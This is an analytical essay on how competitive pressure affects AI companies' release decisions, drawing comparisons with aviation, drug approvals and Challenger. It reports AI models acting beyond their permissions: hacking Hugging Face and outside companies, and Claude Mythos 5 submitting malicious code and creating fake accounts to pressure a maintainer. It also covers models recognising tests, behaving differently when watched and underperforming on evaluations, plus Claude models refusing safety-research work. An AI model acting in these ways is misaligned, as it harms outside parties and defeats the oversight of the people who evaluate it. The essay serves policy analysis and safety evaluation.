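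The best account of the decision is OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's use of memory and its training data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

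The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. It scored well on the company's standard tests, and people seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on a small share of its users. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but none specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the good test results, and later called this "the wrong call".

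The A/B test was weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery. User approval had helped cause the fault, and OpenAI then used it to check for that fault. The expert testers were the more independent check, even though they couldn't explain what was wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

The review also described a gap in the acceptance criteria. Tests for help with dangerous activities could block a release, but OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) to track progress. It promised to treat such behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the warnings were qualitative, and to add tests for sycophancy. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", a lesson about change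 control that also applies to Boeing's MCAS.

This is the best-documented bad release decision by an AI company, but OpenAI's review doesn't mention a rival or a deadline. A company competing for users has a reason to weigh their approval heavily, and that may have influenced the decision. A company with no competitors could make the same mistake if it trusted its numbers too much.

### Models that arrived before their safety reports

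Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, on April 16. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 that year, and its model card is dated August 20, six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety but considered the release experimental. People could already use the model, though, so the label didn't reduce the need for information about its risks. When a report is late, outsiders can't examine the evidence until the model has been in use for weeks, although the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests. A company in a hurry saves time by writing the report after the release. The release and publication dates are easy to verify, but they don't show why the reports were late.

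The practice isn't universal. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra and its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day it released the model. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks have increasingly allowed for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. The changes are easiest to see side by side:

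| Framework | What would trigger the exception | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer reaching, or about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards and press the US government to act |
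| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No trigger needed | Start from a lower set of commitments and add to them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

The key words in OpenAI's clause are "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

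A reasonable argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if attackers can already get the same dangerous help from another company's model. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions held, and the last condition ties its minimum standard to the least careful developer in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new framework was better organized than the old one but "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

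Anthropic's change went further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The February 2026 version dropped that language and divided the old commitments into steps Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did, and recommendations for the whole industry. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

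Anthropic openly acknowledged the role of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

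Competition wasn't the only reason Anthropic changed its policy. The company said its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and better models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report found that security able to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible". According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

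Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which rivals race ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". This means it relaxed its commitment because of competition it expected, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Others replied that the commitment had never been firm, since exceptions in the earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to continue. GovAI's researchers accept that the exceptions existed but say Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding. Their first reaction to the change was negative, but they came to prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also warn that other companies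 might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The revision removed some safeguards that would have applied later but none already in use, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic released a model less safely than before. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped this threshold in the same month that the company said it was becoming difficult to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it.

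Anthropic promised to delay a model that could automate its research in two cases. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay the model if all its close competitors had better safeguards. These promises will matter only if Anthropic knows a lot about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't.

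Companies also relax rules for reasons that have no visible connection to competition. In May 2025, the month its security standard first took effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but changing a requirement just before it applies invites the suspicion that the company couldn't meet it.

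### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

There is also good evidence of companies giving up speed or sales for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organizations that could use the model to repair their own software. Anthropic's framework did not require this restriction, because it had no threshold for hacking skill. A restricted release can also attract publicity and please large customers, so the company may have given up less than it seems.

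Anthropic's restraint didn't bind other companies, and five months later OpenAI released Astra to the public, relying on safeguards and restricted access to its most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that even the general release was staged, starting with a limited group of organizations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". A few days is enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not to learn how determined attackers will behave.

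OpenAI accepted delays and extra expense before that release. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped its models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI also admitted that its limits on Astra would stop some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

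Much of this happened only after an incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke out because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The slowdown was also short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. The framework requires adequate safeguards but sets no minimum delay, so if the new safeguards work, the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, is too harsh in describing OpenAI as going ahead "anyway". However, OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were adequate.

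Competition can also push companies to add safeguards. Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", and it points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It says it has added the relevant safeguards as a precaution when its tests have been inconclusive. In June 2025, two months after the reports of rushed testing, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and wider testing as its models approached its High threshold for biology.

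### Companies that ask for a slowdown

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk.

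In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These statements are evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to move faster than they would like. They are less convincing as explanations of particular decisions because they don't mention any. An executive who says that no company can slow down alone is also giving an excuse for not trying. The employees have less control over releases and so less to excuse, although many probably own shares in their employers.

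David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Expensive testing could have that effect. A mandatory wait could protect whichever company was ahead when it began, though it would also delay that company's next models.

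Safety advocates made a different criticism after Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. They considered it weaker than the main bill already there. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's bill would have required the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. The episode suggests that a company can sincerely want its rivals to slow down and still prefer rules that leave it a lot of freedom. Meanwhile, the government has been pushing for speed as a customer. The Pentagon wants to use new models within 30 days of their release.

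### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

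The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides have a strong interest in being believed, and OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation. A company with access to dangerous models has good reasons to control sensitive information, but an evaluator needs employees who will talk frankly about the company's weaknesses. The company can easily draw the line between protecting secrets and suppressing criticism in its own favor. Neither side has publicly connected the dismissals to a hurried release, so they are weak evidence about competition.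 They matter more for what the public can learn about the next release decision. The public learned about OpenAI's week of testing in 2024 and its shorter tests in 2025 because employees and testers were willing to talk, and people may not be willing to do so if they fear for their jobs.

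## How strong is the evidence that competition weakens readiness decisions?

Commercial or schedule pressure appears in most accounts of the decisions behind the 737 MAX, Uber and Cruise. But investigators studied those decisions because they ended in crashes, and there are no public inquiries into products that worked, even if their makers were just as rushed.

Suppose companies make 100 release decisions, 90 of them under heavy pressure, and ten turn out badly. Even if pressure makes no difference, an investigator who reads only the files on the failures will find it in about nine of the ten, and may well blame it. Hindsight makes this worse, because after an accident everyone knows which of several hundred worried emails mattered, but the people who approved the product had to pick it out at the time.

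To separate the effects of pressure from ordinary error, researchers need to compare decisions made under more and less pressure, including those that turned out well. The products should be equally hard to judge, and the pressure should vary for reasons unrelated to them, such as a calendar deadline. In a single case, the best evidence is a document written before the accident that shows someone setting aside a known doubt to meet a deadline or beat a rival. The recall studies of medical AI compared hundreds of products but didn't measure how rushed the companies were.

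### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple theory of how competition could lead sensible people to take large risks. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

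The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e and µ both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If they choose the same safety level, s, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that then lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε. Winning is worth s on average, so the team gains εs. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2 on average. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above one half. Both end up at one half, and the chance of disaster is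 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have had a 50% chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If µ is 2, skill matters more and two teams gain less by cutting corners, so they choose complete safety. Halving the enmity has the same effect.

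Information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions, and a team that knows its rival is close behind can take few without losing its lead. With full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Frontier AI companies can follow one another's progress on public benchmarks, so the last row probably describes them best. Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skipped precautions.

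These results depend on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that only the first team to finish wins the prize, and that no regulator, court or customer punishes carelessness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A smaller accident might ruin the firm that caused it and help its rivals, which would give firms a reason to be cautious.

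Later models make different assumptions and produce different results. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the team that cuts corners, and whether teams behave safely depends on how far away the prize is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players will race however large the catastrophe might be, because holding back wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe someone else caused. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The models can't show which of these will happen, but researchers can use them to identify what to measure, such as how much time precautions actually take and who would bear the losses from a disaster.

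### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best statistical evidence about hurried approvals comes from medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs it was first twelve months, then ten. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

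In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and that these drugs had more safety problems after reaching the market. FDA officials challenged the finding that year in the journal that had published it. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied a longer period.

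The deadlines clearly changed the timing of decisions. Once the six-month deadline was in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to get approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals of earlier drugs showed no such peak in the sixth month. When the deadline for other drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in their approvals moved too.

The 2012 study also compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious label warning. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but this figure depends on few cases because such withdrawals are rare.

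Other researchers disagree about whether the effect is real. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports on a study by agency staff of more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings. How close the approval came to the deadline predicted neither outcome. But *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a library's summary of a 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, reports that among 222 products, those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). Downing and colleagues also counted the FDA's safety communications, which made up 59 of their 123 events, so the two studies partly measured different outcomes.

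Drugs approved near a deadline may also be harder to judge. Downing and colleagues found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events as products reviewed for longer, perhaps because reviewers finish the easy cases early. If so, comparing early and late approvals confuses the effect of the deadline with the difficulty of judging the drug.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, largely avoided this problem by studying when in the year regulators approved drugs. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before each region's own holiday, Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia, but not before the other region's. Drugs approved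 in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects, and the excess was larger in years when regulators left more approvals until December.

The researchers then tested other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and differences in disease, priority status and market size didn't account for the result. Drugs due for a decision in December also had no more adverse effects than others, so companies didn't seem to be timing risky applications to reach a tired reviewer. But with the fullest controls, the 95% range for the American estimate just includes zero, although the European one is clearer. Cohen and colleagues also couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner.

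The drug studies suggest that hurried regulators tend to approve drugs rather than reject them, because everyone can see an approval immediately, while the harm may take years to appear. Companies have the same incentive to release products, and they also gain revenue. But the FDA has no competitor, so these studies are evidence about time pressure rather than competition. The finding could plausibly apply to competing companies, since a rival's launch date can act as a deadline, but none of the studies tested that.

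### Airline profits and accidents

Competition can also affect safety by reducing the money available for maintenance and training. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the yearly accidents of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

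In this basic comparison, chance could just about explain the result. The link between profits and accidents was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it is unlikely that good managers were producing both high profits and good safety. The link was concentrated among the smaller airlines in the sample. For the largest airlines, profits had no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because the FAA watched those airlines more closely.

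Rose's data provide a nearly direct test of whether competition reduces safety. In 1978, the United States deregulated airline fares and routes, but the FAA continued to regulate safety. Accident risk did not rise afterwards, despite fiercer competition. Many other things changed in those years, but the result suggests that competition need not reduce safety when a regulator enforces a minimum standard.

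A later study suggests that the link with profits is more complicated. It covered 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and is described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and accidents were most likely when profits were close to target. Managers who can just reach a target by trimming costs may be more tempted to do so than managers who have already missed it. If so, a company in serious financial trouble isn't necessarily the one to worry about most.

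Competition can also reward safety. Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to penalize a dangerous airline, which may have to charge lower fares, pay higher wages and spend more on insurance. But they can do this only if they know which airline is dangerous. Savage, of Northwestern University, finds that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and that market failures lead mainstream airlines to offer similar levels of it.

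Customers have even less reason to punish carelessness when somebody else gets hurt. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack does not suffer the harm, unlike a passenger in an airliner crash. Liability could make the developer pay for the damage, if a court could trace the attack to the model and the developer had enough money.

### The decision to launch Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal a gap, and it was 36°F at launch.

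The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, initially agreed. According to the Online Ethics Center, he changed his position during a teleconference, under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's own management.

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was safe to fly. Lund and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that in this meeting they had to prove it was unsafe. There had been too few cold launches to prove either that the seals would fail or that they would hold. Under the normal rule, this uncertainty was a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch once the engineers had to prove the danger.

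The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the recommendation against launching below 53°F or the engineers' continued opposition. It considered it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

After years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the cause of the Challenger disaster was mistake rather than misconduct. Many readers of the commission's report had concluded that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule, and Vaughan at first thought so too, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which people weigh costs and benefits and choose to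 do wrong.

In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers gradually came to accept O-ring damage on returning shuttles that should have alarmed them. They found reasons to consider the damage tolerable, and each safe return made the next case easier to accept. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, describes a second cause in Vaughan's analysis, which is that different parts of the organization kept what they knew to themselves.

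Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than deliberate risk-taking does. The commission described how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It is also hard to accuse senior officials of knowingly gambling when they hadn't heard the objections. The evening before the launch is different, because engineers stated the danger plainly and managers pushed back. Schedule pressure probably mattered in both periods, since a program with no launch schedule could have stopped flying to redesign the joint. But NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster, and schedule pressure alone doesn't explain why this one failed.

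The two explanations call for different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter a manager who knows a launch is dangerous, but it does little when everyone believes the system is safe, as many people did about the Nimrod.

### Five ways that pressure acts

Pressure can weaken a readiness decision without anyone falsifying a test:

- **Changing the criterion:** Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.
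- **Narrowing the tests:** OpenAI reportedly cut its safety testing from months to days.
- **Weakening the tester:** the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational test office.
- **Shifting the burden of proof:** Thiokol's engineers had to show that Challenger was unsafe to launch.
- **Granting exceptions:** the FAA let Boeing leave a modern crew-alerting system off the 737 MAX.

A new policy, a staffing cut or a formal exception is much easier to detect than a shift in the burden of proof, because it usually leaves a document behind. The burden of proof can shift during a conversation, and the people involved may not notice. The presidential commission learned of the Challenger teleconference because Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told it about the call.

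## Which practices from other fields would work for frontier AI?

People in aviation, defense, driving and medicine have been making readiness decisions under pressure for longer than AI companies have, so some of their rules may be worth copying. In the United States, the usual arrangements are:

| | Who signs | Criterion | Main evidence | Rule for changes | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
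| Aviation | The FAA, which delegates many findings to the manufacturer's employees | A catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault | Hazard analysis, a controlled development process, tests | Design changes need approval, which the FAA can delegate | Accident investigations, safety directives, groundings |
| Autonomous weapons | Three senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt | Seven checks without numerical pass marks | Developmental and operational testing | A substantially changed weapon needs new reviews | The military's own monitoring, mostly secret |
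| Driverless cars | The company, and in some states the government too | No unreasonable risk | Simulation, road tests, a safety case | The company reviews changes that affect safety; California approves some | Crash reports, recalls, suspended permits |
| Medical devices | The FDA | Usually equivalence to a device already on sale | Tests on stored data, sometimes a clinical trial | Significant changes need a new submission or an approved plan | Reports of harm, recalls |
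| Frontier AI | The company's executives | The company's own framework | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat safeguards, expert judgment | The company decides | The company's own monitoring, with some incident reports required by law |

A frontier AI company writes the criterion, judges the evidence and signs.

### What frontier AI lacks

IDx-DR examines retinal photographs from people with diabetes, so its maker could test it on 900 such people. Nobody can list every use of a frontier model. People ask the same model to plan holidays, write code and explain lab results, and the developer keeps adding to what it can do. For example, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI extended the model's system card to cover continuously running agents.

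Many of the harms also have no human baseline. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police and insurers have counted crashes for decades. To estimate how much its model adds to the danger of biological weapons, a developer would need to know how often people try to make them and fail for lack of help, and nobody has counted that. Companies sometimes compare a new model with their rivals' models instead, which resembles the chain of equivalence in medical devices. If each company accepted a model 10% riskier than the last one released, the accepted risk would more than double after eight releases.

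Because attackers adapt, engineers can't estimate how often jailbreaks will occur the way they estimate how often gusts of a given strength will hit a wing. Military testers face a similar problem with enemies, but a chatbot's attackers can practice repeatedly on the real product.

The FAA can spend years certifying an airliner because airlines will fly it for decades. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months, so if certification took two years, people would have stopped using most models by the time they were approved.

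Approval at release would also come too late for some harms. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists incidents in which models attacked real systems, several during testing. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests in May 2026, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Other fields partly address this problem by requiring permission before some tests. A new airliner needs an experimental certificate before its first test flight, and California requires a permit before a company tests a driverless car on public roads. The equivalent for AI is to decide whether a model is ready before it gets internet access, tools or work inside the company.

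Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the company could update the whole fleet. Once the weights are public, a developer can't update or withdraw the copies on other people's computers, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to judge the model by what it can do without safeguards.

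### Models that recognize tests

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The pollution controls worked fully in the laboratory, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of tests and many test scenarios look artificial.

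Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes four tests in five, testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that measurement more precise but won't bring it closer to 5%.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how hard this is to determine in practice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do the work. But UK AISI warns that the method might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when it is confident of success, so the result doesn't show that the models would never sabotage research.

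In July, the institute accidentally got evidence about real targets. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it was running cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters off when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

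The model may have attacked because it treated the whole internet as part of the exercise. AISI tested this explanation by replaying the scenario, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said it would be harmful. A developer who had tested the model only by asking it questions would have found the answers reassuring.

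Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether their behavior improved or they were reacting to the test.

Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. This works only if the model recognizes the test in its written reasoning, and Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, as OpenAI does by reusing real conversations. But a realistic hacking test needs real software and perhaps a working internet connection, which AISI's agents used to reach outsiders.

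Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise compare a model's test results with its behavior in real use, but only after people have started using it.

### Setting targets before the tests

A company could write down each test, the score that would count as a failure, and how it would respond to a failure, then give the document to an outsider before testing begins. It could still replace a badly designed test, as long as it did so before seeing any results and recorded the reason. This would partly address Anthropic's complaint that its best tests change too often to specify in advance.

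The company has to design the tests anyway, so the main drawback of committing in advance to act on the results is lost flexibility. This practice suits safeguards especially well. For example, a developer might commit to hold back a model if, within 500 hours, outside experts found a jailbreak that worked on most questions about weapons.

Preset targets work less well for dangerous abilities, because a model can stay under the limit by underperforming and the developer may not know which ability to test. A company can also choose easy tests or redefine the threshold. Anthropic, for example, redefined its threshold for automated AI research. An outsider who has the original document can at least see what changed.

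### Requiring senior approval for greater risks

The Pentagon's practice of requiring more senior approval for greater risks would add little to major AI releases, which senior executives already approve. It could help AI companies decide who should approve each of their frequent updates. A product manager might approve an update that left every danger score unchanged, while the head of safety would have to approve one that raised a score.

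Only the board or someone outside the company is above the chief executive. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since scheduled board reviews for January.

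Board members would need some time to study each decision, but that is worth it for a model that might be catastrophic. However, more senior people often know less about the system, as the approvals of the MCAS redesign and the Challenger launch showed. A company could reduce this problem by requiring staff who disagree with a release to write down their reasons, and by sending these to the board unedited. Someone outside the product team would also need to rate the risk, since the rating determines who has to sign off.

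### A tester the developer can't overrule or defund

The Pentagon's operational test office is independent of the people who build weapons, but the defense secretary could still cut its staff. An AI tester would therefore need money that neither the developers nor a single official could take away, such as a fee set by law.

Developers also shouldn't be able to pick the most lenient tester. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that calls for outside evaluators. The Decoder reports that the evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning them would prevent "evaluator shopping". Under the White House accord, the six companies are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If each company can choose and replace its auditor, the auditors will have a reason to avoid reporting problems.

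The testing agency also needs enough staff. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a mandatory test is only as strong as the agency that carries it out, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each review took 15 people six weeks, CAISI would need only about 40 testers. It might struggle to keep them, because the companies they tested could pay them much more.

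The tester also has to be able to delay a release. If AISI had been able to delay Astra's release until it finished its hardest cyber test, it could also have tested the safeguards. But the defenders who use Astra to repair their software would have had to wait.

### Approving particular uses and numbers of users

Waymo's Safety Board limits how many miles the company's fleet may drive. An AI company could similarly approve a model for a certain number of users, with internet access and the model's most dangerous hacking skills turned off. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted powerful models in roughly this way.

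A large AI service can gather evidence much faster than a car fleet. By the rule of three, a company needs about three million conversations without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in a million. If the company released a model to 1% of a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would have three million conversations in three days, provided it could check them all. Each stage of a rollout could therefore be short and still rule out common failures.

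Three days is far too short for slowly developing harms to appear. A person using a model to make a weapon might need months, and one such person could be enough to cause serious harm. Limiting the number of users does little to reduce that risk unless the company also chooses them carefully.

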